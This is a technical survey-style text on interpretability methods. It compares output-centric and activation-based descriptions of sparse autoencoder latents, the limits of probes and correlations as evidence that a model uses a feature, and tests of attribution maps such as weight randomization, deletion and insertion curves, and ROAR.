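Most automated descriptions of latents come from a language model that reads the texts on which a latent is most active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares this method, MaxAct, with two others. VocabProj describes the latent from its logit-lens tokens. TokenChange raises the latent's activation and describes it from the tokens whose logits change most.

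Each description went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of texts, one generated while the latent's activation was raised and two generated while random latents were raised, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

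For SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, MaxAct descriptions, which are based on activating texts, passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. They carry some information about effects, but less than the alternatives. MaxAct did better on the input test, although a combination of the other two methods was only 3.5 points behind. Combining descriptions from activations and effects raised scores on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. Even VocabProj failed the output test for many latents, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this test is fairly noisy.

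The two descriptions of a feature can complement each other. One feature was active on sentences about business and competition, and raising it promoted the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and clearly unrelated in 13%. In the rest, one was broader or they described different aspects of the latent.

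Parkhamchuk and Payne report that automated explanations from Delphi, a tool for describing latents, failed 38% of the time, and they list misidentified output latents among the causes. They then built an agent that could run causal experiments and revise its explanations. Its explanations scored about the same as Delphi's, so access to interventions didn't by itself improve explanations by this measure.

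### The same latent in different contexts

A latent can have a large effect on every prompt and still appear to have little effect when averaged over prompts. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from the prompt. On one prompt it raises the logit of "apple" by 2, on another it raises the logit of "car" by 2, and so on for 100 prompts, each with a different word. Averaged over the 100 prompts, its effect on any one word's logit is only 0.02.

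Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE. For each latent, they used up to 64 contexts in which it was active:

1. Set the latent to zero and record how every logit changes, compared with the SAE's unedited reconstruction. The result is a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary.
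2. Compare the directions of these vectors across contexts. The average cosine similarity between pairs is close to 1 if the latent always has the same kind of effect, and 0 in the copying example.
3. If there is no single direction, test for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or a small number of shared dimensions.

The latents studied fall into two groups. "Value-like" latents help represent a fixed fact, in this case which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" latents are active when the model performs an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. The pointer-like group also includes latents from a translation task, which mixes the two roles.

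Of 239 pointer-like candidates, only three had effects in one consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fit none of these patterns. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data to classify, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Effects with some low-dimensional structure were more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE.

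The pointer-like latents still affected the model's answers. Hoang and colleagues tested them on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. In one task, the model had to find a known combination of words in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to it. Removing nine pointer-like latents together lowered accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. This control is much stricter than removing random latents, and it directly separates activity from effect. Removing the pointer-like latents lowered accuracy more than removing the matched latents in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE (95.7% against 98.3%).

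These results come from one layer of one small model, and removing latents jointly doesn't show that each one matters individually. Still, the results show why finding no effect on one target token is weak evidence about a latent that supports an operation. Measuring the correct answer's logit on each prompt would avoid averaging effects on different words.

### When weak or absent activations matter

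A weakly active feature can also have a large effect. In the zebra example, stripes was the least active feature but decided the label. Standard SAE training penalises errors by their size in the activation vector, so representing such a feature poorly adds little to the loss. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that this biases SAEs towards neglecting features with small activations and strong effects. Part of such a feature may then end up in the reconstruction error.

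A feature can matter even when its activation is zero. Suppose a classifier computes the "horse" logit as 6 − 3 · stripes. On a photograph of a horse, the stripes activation is 0, so the logit is 6. Setting the activation to 0 changes nothing, but setting it to 1, a value it might have on a zebra, lowers the logit to 3. The absence of stripes therefore supports "horse", but we can detect this only by raising the activation.

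A latent that was never active in a collection of texts can sometimes still be activated, so dismissing it is also risky. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" latents from Gemma-2-2B and wrote prompts using the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers. For most of the latents that activated, a start-of-text marker and one other token were enough. Such short prompts are unusual, so these latents may rarely matter in practice.

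### Does the dictionary describe the model or its data?

An SAE is trained on one layer's activations, without information about how later layers use them. Its latents may therefore describe structure in the data rather than the variables the model computes with. Four simple cases show how this could happen.

- A model receives two numbers and treats them independently, but in the data every pair lies on a complicated curve. The activations follow the curve too, so an SAE may learn latents for its segments even though nothing in the model depends on the curve.
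- A model does use the curve, but later layers divide it into 100 parts, very fine in some places and coarse in others. An SAE with 500 latents will probably divide it differently.
- Later layers use colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty favours one "red square" latent over separate latents for "red" and "square", just as it favours feature absorption, so the SAE learns combinations that the model doesn't treat as units.
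- Ten neurons together approximate x², and later layers read only the one weighted sum that gives this result. The neurons' activations also vary in other directions, which are by-products of the calculation, and an SAE has no way of telling them from the useful one.

The curve in the first case and the by-products in the last can produce strongly active latents that have no effect on the output. In the other two cases, latents can affect the output without matching the model's own variables.

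Intervening on a latent, by removing or raising it, shows whether it affects the output. This is enough to solve the problem in the first and last cases. But a direction that is merely close to one the model uses would also pass this test, and the test can't be used to find directions that the dictionary has missed.

Another objection is that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides things differently from the model. The contributions of "red square" and "red circle" to a later feature together show what red things contribute, and people may find these latents much easier to understand than neurons. Defenders of the original argument reply that a layer's neurons also contain all the information, without any reconstruction error, so a dictionary would be unnecessary if it were enough to work out the model's variables later. This reply is right about accuracy but doesn't address readability,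 so it is stronger when the goal is to recover the exact steps of the model's computation than when it is to translate the model's representations into human terms.

The four cases also don't prove that SAEs fail in practice. Even the argument's defenders accept that it isn't decisive, and it is unclear how common these cases are in large models. Using more than one layer doesn't necessarily help. If a block only rotates the curve in the first case, a transcoder that imitates the block could still learn latents for the curve's segments. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats an SAE's directions only as candidates for the model's features until further evaluation identifies them.

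### Training dictionaries on effects

If the trouble is that SAE training ignores effects, one remedy is to include them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's output into the model and run the remaining layers. They train the SAE to minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ · Σᵢ fᵢ

Here y and ŷ are the model's output probabilities without and with the SAE, and KL measures how much they differ. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with strength φ. The model's own weights stay fixed. Representing a direction that doesn't affect the output no longer reduces the loss, so the sparsity penalty discourages latents for it.

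With this objective, the altered activations could produce the right output through a different computation from the original. A second version therefore also penalizes differences in the activations of all later layers, but not in the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
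|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the standard SAE for almost the same increase in loss. This suggests that much of what a standard SAE represents isn't needed for the output. Braun and colleagues also found that the standard SAE faithfully represented a direction with little functional importance, while the third SAE did not.

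The purely end-to-end version reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately than the standard SAE, so the loophole is a concern. Another drawback is that its latents varied with the random starting point of training. Adding the later-layer penalty brought the errors in the last layers close to those of the standard SAE while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard SAE. A larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably help the standard SAE, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference.

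Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that chooses which latents stay active using both their activations and how sensitive the output is to the layer's activations. With k equal to 1, a latent with an activation of 5 and an effect of 0.1 per unit would normally be chosen over one with an activation of 1 and an effect of 2 per unit. Weighting by effect selects the second latent instead, because the contributions are 0.5 and 2. At the same sparsity, gradient SAEs preserved the model's performance better than standard ones, and the researchers found some evidence that gradient SAE latents were more effective for steering on average.

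*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists dictionaries optimised for their effect on model behaviour among the available designs. But Arad and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Hoang and colleagues all used public SAEs trained mainly for reconstruction, so their results don't show whether end-to-end or gradient training would produce latents with more consistent effects. Hoang and colleagues call for training objectives that go beyond factual recall to include operations such as copying.

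## Can a correlation or a probe show that a feature is used?

Recording a model's activations takes less work than intervening on them, so many studies look for important features by checking which activations vary with a property of the input or with the model's answer. They can compute a correlation for each feature separately, or train a probe to read the property from many features at once.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that this type of classifier can extract. It doesn't show that the model's later layers use it, as the grass feature in the zebra example illustrates. A probe's accuracy can also exaggerate how much of the information is in the activations, because the probe is trained on labelled examples and may learn to compute part of the answer itself.

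### How much does the probe learn by itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in all sentences. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They proposed checking a probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

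| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, which uses random tags. A probe that can memorise random tags this well could also have memorised much of the real task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

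Selectivity can also rank two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. Replacing the language model with one that had random weights substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods the paper compared. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, this replacement shouldn't have mattered. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

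Researchers still use control tasks, and newer ones test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed states at different points in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between these points, so a probe could score well by detecting only which point a state came from. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same point, which keeps each point's success rate but removes any other link to the label. All 50 probes did better than this control. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

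### Information that the task doesn't need

A probe can pass these controls and still find information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on data where the probed property could not help with the task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They started with a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same whatever the answer, so it could not help a model choose one. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects.

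They then probed the trained models for the property, using separate sentences in which it did vary. For comparison, they probed models trained on the same number of unfiltered pairs. These are the probe accuracies for one of the four sentence encoders, where guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
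| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The other encoders gave similar results, with accuracies between 72% and 83% for properties that had been constant. Memorising words doesn't explain these accuracies, because no word that mattered for a probing task occurred in both the probe's training and test sets.

Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In a further experiment with artificial data, probes detected a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the models' task.

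These were small models from before transformers became standard in this field, but one clear case is enough for the argument. Large language models are even more likely to carry information that a particular task doesn't need, because they learn from text of every kind.

### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove the property from the activations and watch what happens to the model's behaviour. With linear probes, this can work as follows:

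1. Train a probe to read the property, such as part of speech, and take the direction v (of length 1) that it uses.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector h, leaving h − (v · h)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no probe does better than chance.
4. Run the later layers on the result and measure the change in the model's predictions.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task.

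The third step matters because a model may store the same information along several directions. If removing one direction has no effect, the model may be using another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test". Its probes were at least 99.97% accurate on a task about whether a count is odd or even, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%, so the quality of the probes was not the problem.

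Removing a property can also make it look used when it isn't. If every zebra in the training photographs stands on grass, a probe for grass may partly rely on the stripes feature. Removing the probe's direction then damages the stripes feature too, and the zebra logit falls even though the model doesn't use grass.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the encoded property instead of removing it, which is closer to activation patching. Changing the property tests whether the model responds to the property's value in the expected way, whereas removing it tests only whether the model does worse without it.

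### Informative but unused, used but uninformative

Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of the first kind of failure. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and the output is x₂. A probe that predicts the output from x₁ fits perfectly, with a slope of 1. This slope implies that raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1, but raising x₁ alone does nothing because the output depends only on x₂.

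The opposite failure involves a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the answer but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose the signal is 1 for a zebra and −1 for a horse, and unrelated noise is equally often 2 and −2. One feature is x₁ = signal + noise and the other is x₂ = noise. The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly.

| Animal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output with x₂ set to 0 |
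|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Zebra | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Horse | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The correlation between x₂ and the animal is zero, and a probe on x₂ alone does no better than chance. Yet setting x₂ to zero gives the wrong sign in two of the four cases, which lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Searching for features one at a time by correlation would miss x₂. A linear probe on both features would give x₂ a weight of −1, so a joint probe can give a large weight to a feature that carries no information by itself.

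### Do attribution methods track informativeness?

Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give credit to a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in requiring an important feature to have a statistical association with the answer. A method that highlights x₂ is wrong by that standard, but right if the aim is to find out what the model uses. Requiring an association suits someone looking for signs of a disease in medical images, while crediting whatever the model uses suits someone who wants to predict how the model will behave.

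Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution in practice depends on how informative a feature is. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third it never appeared. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version.

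The networks from the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 92.3 out of 100 on similar pictures to 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. For networks from the second version, AUROC stayed between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three kinds of test picture.

The researchers then computed heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP, for the same pictures with and without a watermark. The average importance in the watermarked area, relative to the whole picture, was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without, whichever version the network had learned from. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%.

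A bright watermark in a heat map is weak evidence that the network has learned to associate the watermark with a class. The maps may still be accurate about whether the network uses it. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance, and watermarks did disturb these networks. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 when half the pictures had watermarks. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so their measure cannot distinguish a watermark that consistently favours "dog" from one that pushes the output in different directions. The comparison between the first two versions is stronger evidence against the maps, because those networks depended on the watermark very differently but had almost the same heat maps.

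Another experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But one LRP variant and a gradient-based version of Shapley values now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three sets of networks. This fits the formulas given earlier, which multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's distance from the baseline. A bright pixel is far from a baseline of zero in the original encoding but close to it in the reversed one.

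### Why observations don't determine the effect of an intervention

The (X, X) example is one case of a general limit that Guo and colleagues prove. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs of 1 and 3. Several functions fit these data equally well:

| Output function | First prompt | Second prompt | Effect of raising x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
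| x₁ + 100x₂ | 1 | 3 | +100 |
| x₁ − 100x₂ | 1 | 3 | −100 |

Every correlation, difference of averages or probe computed from these data is the same for all three functions. The prompts never vary x₂, so the data contain no evidence about what x₂ does. In general, observations can't determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect if the intervention's average change to the activations isn't a combination of the differences between observed activations.

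That condition is easy to meet in practice. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so the prompts in a group varied in at most 10 directions. The layers they studied had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates per position. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering change lay outside the directions the prompts covered.

The theorem doesn't rule out learning about interventions from enough data, because more varied prompts would cover more directions. It also assumes almost nothing about the function the model computes. Someone who has the model's weights can use a backward pass to find the slope in every direction. But a probe's prediction can be wrong even when the prompts cover every direction.

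### Three sources of error

To compare a probe with an intervention, one has to turn the probe's slope into a prediction. Guo and colleagues fit a line that predicts the output from a score, which is the activation vector's component along a latent's decoder direction. They multiply the slope by the average change that the intervention makes to this score. They compare the result with the intervention attribution, which is the average over prompts of the gradient estimate used in attribution patching. The gap between the two is exactly the sum of three terms, and each of their examples isolates one:

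| Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Raise x₁ by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The first row shows the **Stein residual**, the difference between the slope across prompts and the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero when the output is a linear function of the activations.

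The second row shows the **omitted-variable term**. Across prompts, the feature that the probe reads varies with other features, so the slope includes their effects, while the intervention changes only that one feature. The omitted variable can also be the same latent at another position. If a probe reads only the last token and a latent is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts that removing the latent will have no effect.

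In the third row, the error comes from the **edit–gradient covariance**. Setting x to zero changes x by 0 on the first prompt and by −2 on the second. The output is sensitive to x only on the second prompt, where the slope is 1, so the output changes by 0 and −2, an average of −1. The probe multiplies the average change in x, −1, by a single slope of ½, which gives −½. Steering makes the same change on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

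The probe's prediction is sometimes closer to the true effect than the gradient's. In the third row, the output falls from 1 to 0 on one prompt and stays at 0 on the other, so the average effect is −½, as the probe predicted. The gradient's prediction is off because it ignores curvature. In the first row, the true average effect is 4, and the gradient comes closer. The decomposition explains why a probe differs from a first-order estimate, but only real interventions can show which of them predicts better.

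### Testing the predictions

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on four language models, with one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and occupations, completing antonyms, choosing between two names, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the right answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe that pooled all the prompts would mostly have reflected differences between answers and lengths.

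To select latents, they used FDFI, a statistical method that tests how important each latent is for predicting the output. They then compared the probe and the gradient for each selected latent on each task:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent–task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
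| Right sign for ablations, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign for ablations, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The second row shows results for steering by one unit at the last position, where the probe's slope is its prediction. A typical slope was more than 20 times as large as the attribution. The last two rows show results for removing one latent at a time, and include only removals that changed the output. The Llama results are much less certain than the others because they come from 23 pairs.

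The probe's 17% to 35% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe read only the last position, while the removal covered every position except the first. Almost a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a noticeable attribution but were never active at the last position, so the probe predicted zero for them.

Guo and colleagues therefore also tried probes that average over all positions. These probes ignored at most 2% of the latents but still overstated the attribution. Their predictions differed in sign from the attribution about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, but only about 16% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B.

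Noise alone probably doesn't explain the low ratios, although slopes estimated from a few prompts can be large by accident. In a simulation where the true slope equalled the attribution and the rest was noise, the median ratio was between 6.7% and 22.6%, well above the observed values. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of pairs, but this evidence is weaker because noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

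The researchers also steered the ten latents per task with the largest probe slopes. When the changes were small, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the slope was in all 380 cases. This is a weak test, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, and these changes typically altered the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

Larger changes are more informative. The researchers next steered each latent selected by FDFI by its highest observed activation. The attribution had the right sign in about 95% to 98% of cases, but in 4% to 24% the measured effect differed from it by more than half its size. At five times that strength, 65% to 74% of cases had errors that large. The attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was in at least 95% of cases, but it no longer reliably estimated how much the output would change.

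In the "Turkish" example from the opening section, which comes from the same experiments, the gradient predicted both results well. It predicted that removing the latent FDFI ranked first would change the log-probability by 0.012 standardised units, and the measured change was 0.015. It predicted a change of 0.224 for the latent ranked 23rd, and the measured change was 0.201. The pattern was the same but weaker on two similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy. The example is favourable to attribution because it was chosen only from cases where selection by attribution had beaten selection by FDFI.

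### Finding candidates

Correlations can still narrow down which features to test. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered models with groups of latents chosen by simple statistics, such as the difference in average activation between wanted and unwanted outputs. On a task of making text less toxic, steering with latents chosen by this difference raised the success rate from 62.8% to 80.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 62.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B.

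The exact ranking was less useful. Liu and colleagues kept the 50 highest-ranked latents and added 50 drawn at random from roughly the next 100. They repeated the draw 32 times, and some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, which can give one of two similar latents a high score and the other a low one. Adding latents whose decoder directions resembled those of high-ranked ones raised the Llama result to 85.3% but made almost no difference on Gemma.

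These successes are compatible with the poor predictions for single latents, because steering with 100 latents at once can work even if many of them contribute nothing, while a claim about one latent depends on that latent alone.

Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing sets of up to ten latents to remove, and measured the effects on prompts not used for the attribution-based choice. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage could have been due to which tasks the researchers included, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. The measure also favours attribution, because those sets were chosen to have a large effect on the same output, and a larger effect isn't always more useful.

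A shortlist based on correlations will leave out suppressors and may leave out latents that are active only at positions the statistic doesn't include. Researchers who have the model's weights don't need this shortlist, because one backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of every latent in a layer. They can rank all the latents by attribution, test the highest-ranked ones at the strength they intend to use, and use correlations to find out what those latents respond to.

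## How can we tell whether an attribution is right?

A heat map is faithful only if the classifier's output depends on the highlighted pixels. A map that highlights the zebra in a photograph is plausible because a person would look there too, but the classifier might rely on the meadow. The crowd workers described earlier judged Grad-CAM's less faithful maps to be more focused on the object.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture, to illustrate the problem. Its output looked strikingly similar to some methods' heat maps, even though it doesn't use a classifier. Checking a heat map is hard because nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network.

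### Randomizing the weights or the labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are gone. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores.

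A second test trains a new network on shuffled labels. This network memorises more than 95% of its training set but does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

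The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

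This happens because both rules multiply by the input (or its distance from the baseline). Suppose a picture is black except for two bright pixels, each with a value of 5. If randomization changes the gradients at those pixels from 1 and −2 to −2 and 1, the scores change from 5 and −10 to −10 and 5. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, but the pixel that supports the class changes from the first to the second.

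*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random numbers would score extremely well on the randomization test. Two independent noise maps have nothing in common, so the map changes completely when the weights are randomized. The paper proves a version of this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as the plain gradient.

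Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when only the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomization. They randomized the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and found that LRP's maps kept much of their structure, including blank areas of water and grass. In ResNet-34, where skip connections copy activations past each block, even the logits before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated.

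The randomization tests also rank methods differently from other tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly under randomization but clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues occluded parts of the picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that guided backpropagation does well on other measures despite failing the randomization tests.

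Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The test is more convincing for rejecting a method, especially when every layer is random, because there are then no trained lower layers to justify the maps staying similar.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer and takes the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the maps show which parts of the image the model uses. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because noise would also have produced a low similarity.

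### Deletion and insertion

The occlusion test is one form of a deletion curve. To make a deletion curve, we remove pixels in order of score, highest first, and record the class's probability after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and a large area is better. Han and colleagues used insertion to test their maps for SAE latents.

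The two curves can disagree. Suppose a picture has four regions, of which only a and b matter, and the output is either 0 or 1. A correct map ranks the regions a, b, c, d, while a faulty one ranks them a, c, d, b. With straight lines between the steps, the areas are:

| | Output needs both a and b | Output needs either a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct map | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, faulty map | 0.125 | 0.875 |
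| Insertion, correct map | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Insertion, faulty map | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Suppose two attribution maps both rank region a first, but only one ranks region b second. A deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked regions first, can't distinguish the maps when the output needs both regions, because removing a is already enough to lose the output. An insertion test, which starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked regions first, can't distinguish them when either region is enough, because adding a already restores the output. It therefore makes sense to report both the deletion and insertion curves.

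Both curves use half-deleted pictures, which are unlike anything in the training data. The probability may therefore fall because the picture has become strange rather than because it has lost what the classifier used. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with a blurred copy to keep the pictures closer to normal, but no replacement is neutral. For example, turning deleted pixels black may favour an attribution method that also uses a black baseline.

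### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test picture, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on pictures with holes, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information, not that the holes were unfamiliar. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

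But a retrained network can learn to use different features, so its accuracy may not show which features the original network used. Suppose again that every zebra in the data stands on grass and every horse on sand, and that the original classifier uses only the stripes. A faithful map highlights the stripes. When we remove them and retrain, the new network learns to use the grass and is as accurate as before, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that wrongly highlights the grass gets the same score, because the new network can use the stripes.

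The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map highlights the whole animal, removing those pixels leaves a zebra-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels contained information that a network can't get from the rest of the picture. This is useful to know about a dataset but doesn't show which pixels the original network used. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, since it trains a new network for every method and every fraction of removed pixels.

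### Planting a feature

Researchers can check attributions against a known answer by adding an artificial cue to the training pictures. If the cue appears mostly with one class, the network will probably learn to rely on it, which they can confirm by removing the cue and measuring the loss of accuracy. A second network, trained on pictures in which the cue is useless, serves as a control. A good attribution method should give clearly different results for the two networks. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment used this design, and the heat maps it tested were almost the same for networks that differed greatly in how much they depended on the watermark.

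The results may not carry over to natural features, which are often less distinct than a watermark or a border. Khakzar proposes using an existing network to generate features that have a chosen effect on that network's output. These features are still artificial, but they provide a controlled test of attributions for that network.

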